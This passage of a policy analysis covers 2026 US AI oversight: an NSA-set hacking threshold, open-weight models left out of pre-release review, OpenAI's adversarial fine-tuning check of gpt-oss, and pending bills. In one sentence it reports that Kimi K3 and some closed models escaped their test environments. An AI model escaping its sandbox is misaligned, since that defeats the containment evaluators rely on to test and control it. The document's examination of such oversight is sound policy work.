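The June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' analyses, attributes this change of course to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Claude Mythos.

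Like NTIA's thresholds, this threshold depends on what a model can do. It also drops the old order's minimum size, which left out small models. But it covers only hacking, and outsiders cannot check where the NSA has set it or whether a given model has crossed it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, warns that decisions about who may use AI are quietly moving out of open politics.

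The August framework does not apply the threshold to open models. Axios reported that companies can submit closed models for review, and that the text says nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* also reported that the framework left out open-weight models, and suggested that the administration might want more American ones. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework as of September 10. A month later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unresolved question.

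Leaving open models out of the review before release is hard to defend, since that is the last point at which a warning could change the decision to release them. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argued for including them, noting that Kimi K3, like some closed models, had escaped its test environment, though without breaking into anyone else's systems. The practical objection is that Chinese developers would not volunteer. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3. But CAISI tested that model before its weights were due to be released, and an American developer of open models might well volunteer.

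OpenAI had shown how a developer could run such a check before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as a capable attacker might. They used the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as the threshold. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below High. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not substantially advance what open models could do in either field.

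This test measured marginal risk much better than a test of the model's refusals would have, because it covered what users could do after removing the safeguards and compared the result with both closed and open models. Its weakness is that OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the test and stood to gain from the release. Less than three weeks before the release, OpenAI had also decided as a precaution to treat ChatGPT agent, a closed system, as having High capability in biology, which was the sort of warning sign NTIA wanted to track.

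### Power to act

The June 2026 order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president could not have imposed licensing by order without an existing or new statute to rely on, and that courts would have blocked the attempt.

For closed models, informal pressure has partly replaced legal power. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations vetted by the government. According to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, the company did so under pressure from the administration and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits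 and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is some progress on NTIA's plan, since NTIA had wanted the government to encourage audits of leading closed models.

Pressure works on companies that need the government's goodwill, and Moonshot doesn't need it. Export law, one of the powers NTIA mentioned, is also a poor fit. When the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of advanced models in January 2025, it exempted open ones, and the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at certain chokepoints.

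The administration has considered ways to limit the use of Chinese open models in the United States. Axios reported on a possible order that would let American companies host them only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials also weighed putting developers on the Entity List, which would cut off American access without a license. By October 2026, they had not listed any developers for copying American models' outputs, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

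Restrictions of this kind would now affect many American businesses. In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies across the economy already use Chinese open-weight models, mainly because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that much of this use is hard to track. NTIA had listed the number of people and systems using a model among the factors to monitor, and the government evidently still cannot count them. The committee's recommendations include building an American alternative and finding out which models are running where. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing their lower costs (Dille, 2026).

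Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would supply the missing legal power, at least for some models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations and a power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model's release. SAFE would put government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government safety standards. FRONTIER has no binding federal standards.

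The comparison does not cover how the bills treat open weights. A power to block release could stop an American developer from publishing weights if the law counts publication as a release. Congress would need separate rules for hosting and using foreign models, because that power could not stop a company in Beijing. Timing is also a problem because most of SAFE's measures would start only after 18 months, although it would allow emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, they will match today's best closed models at hacking long before those 18 months are up.
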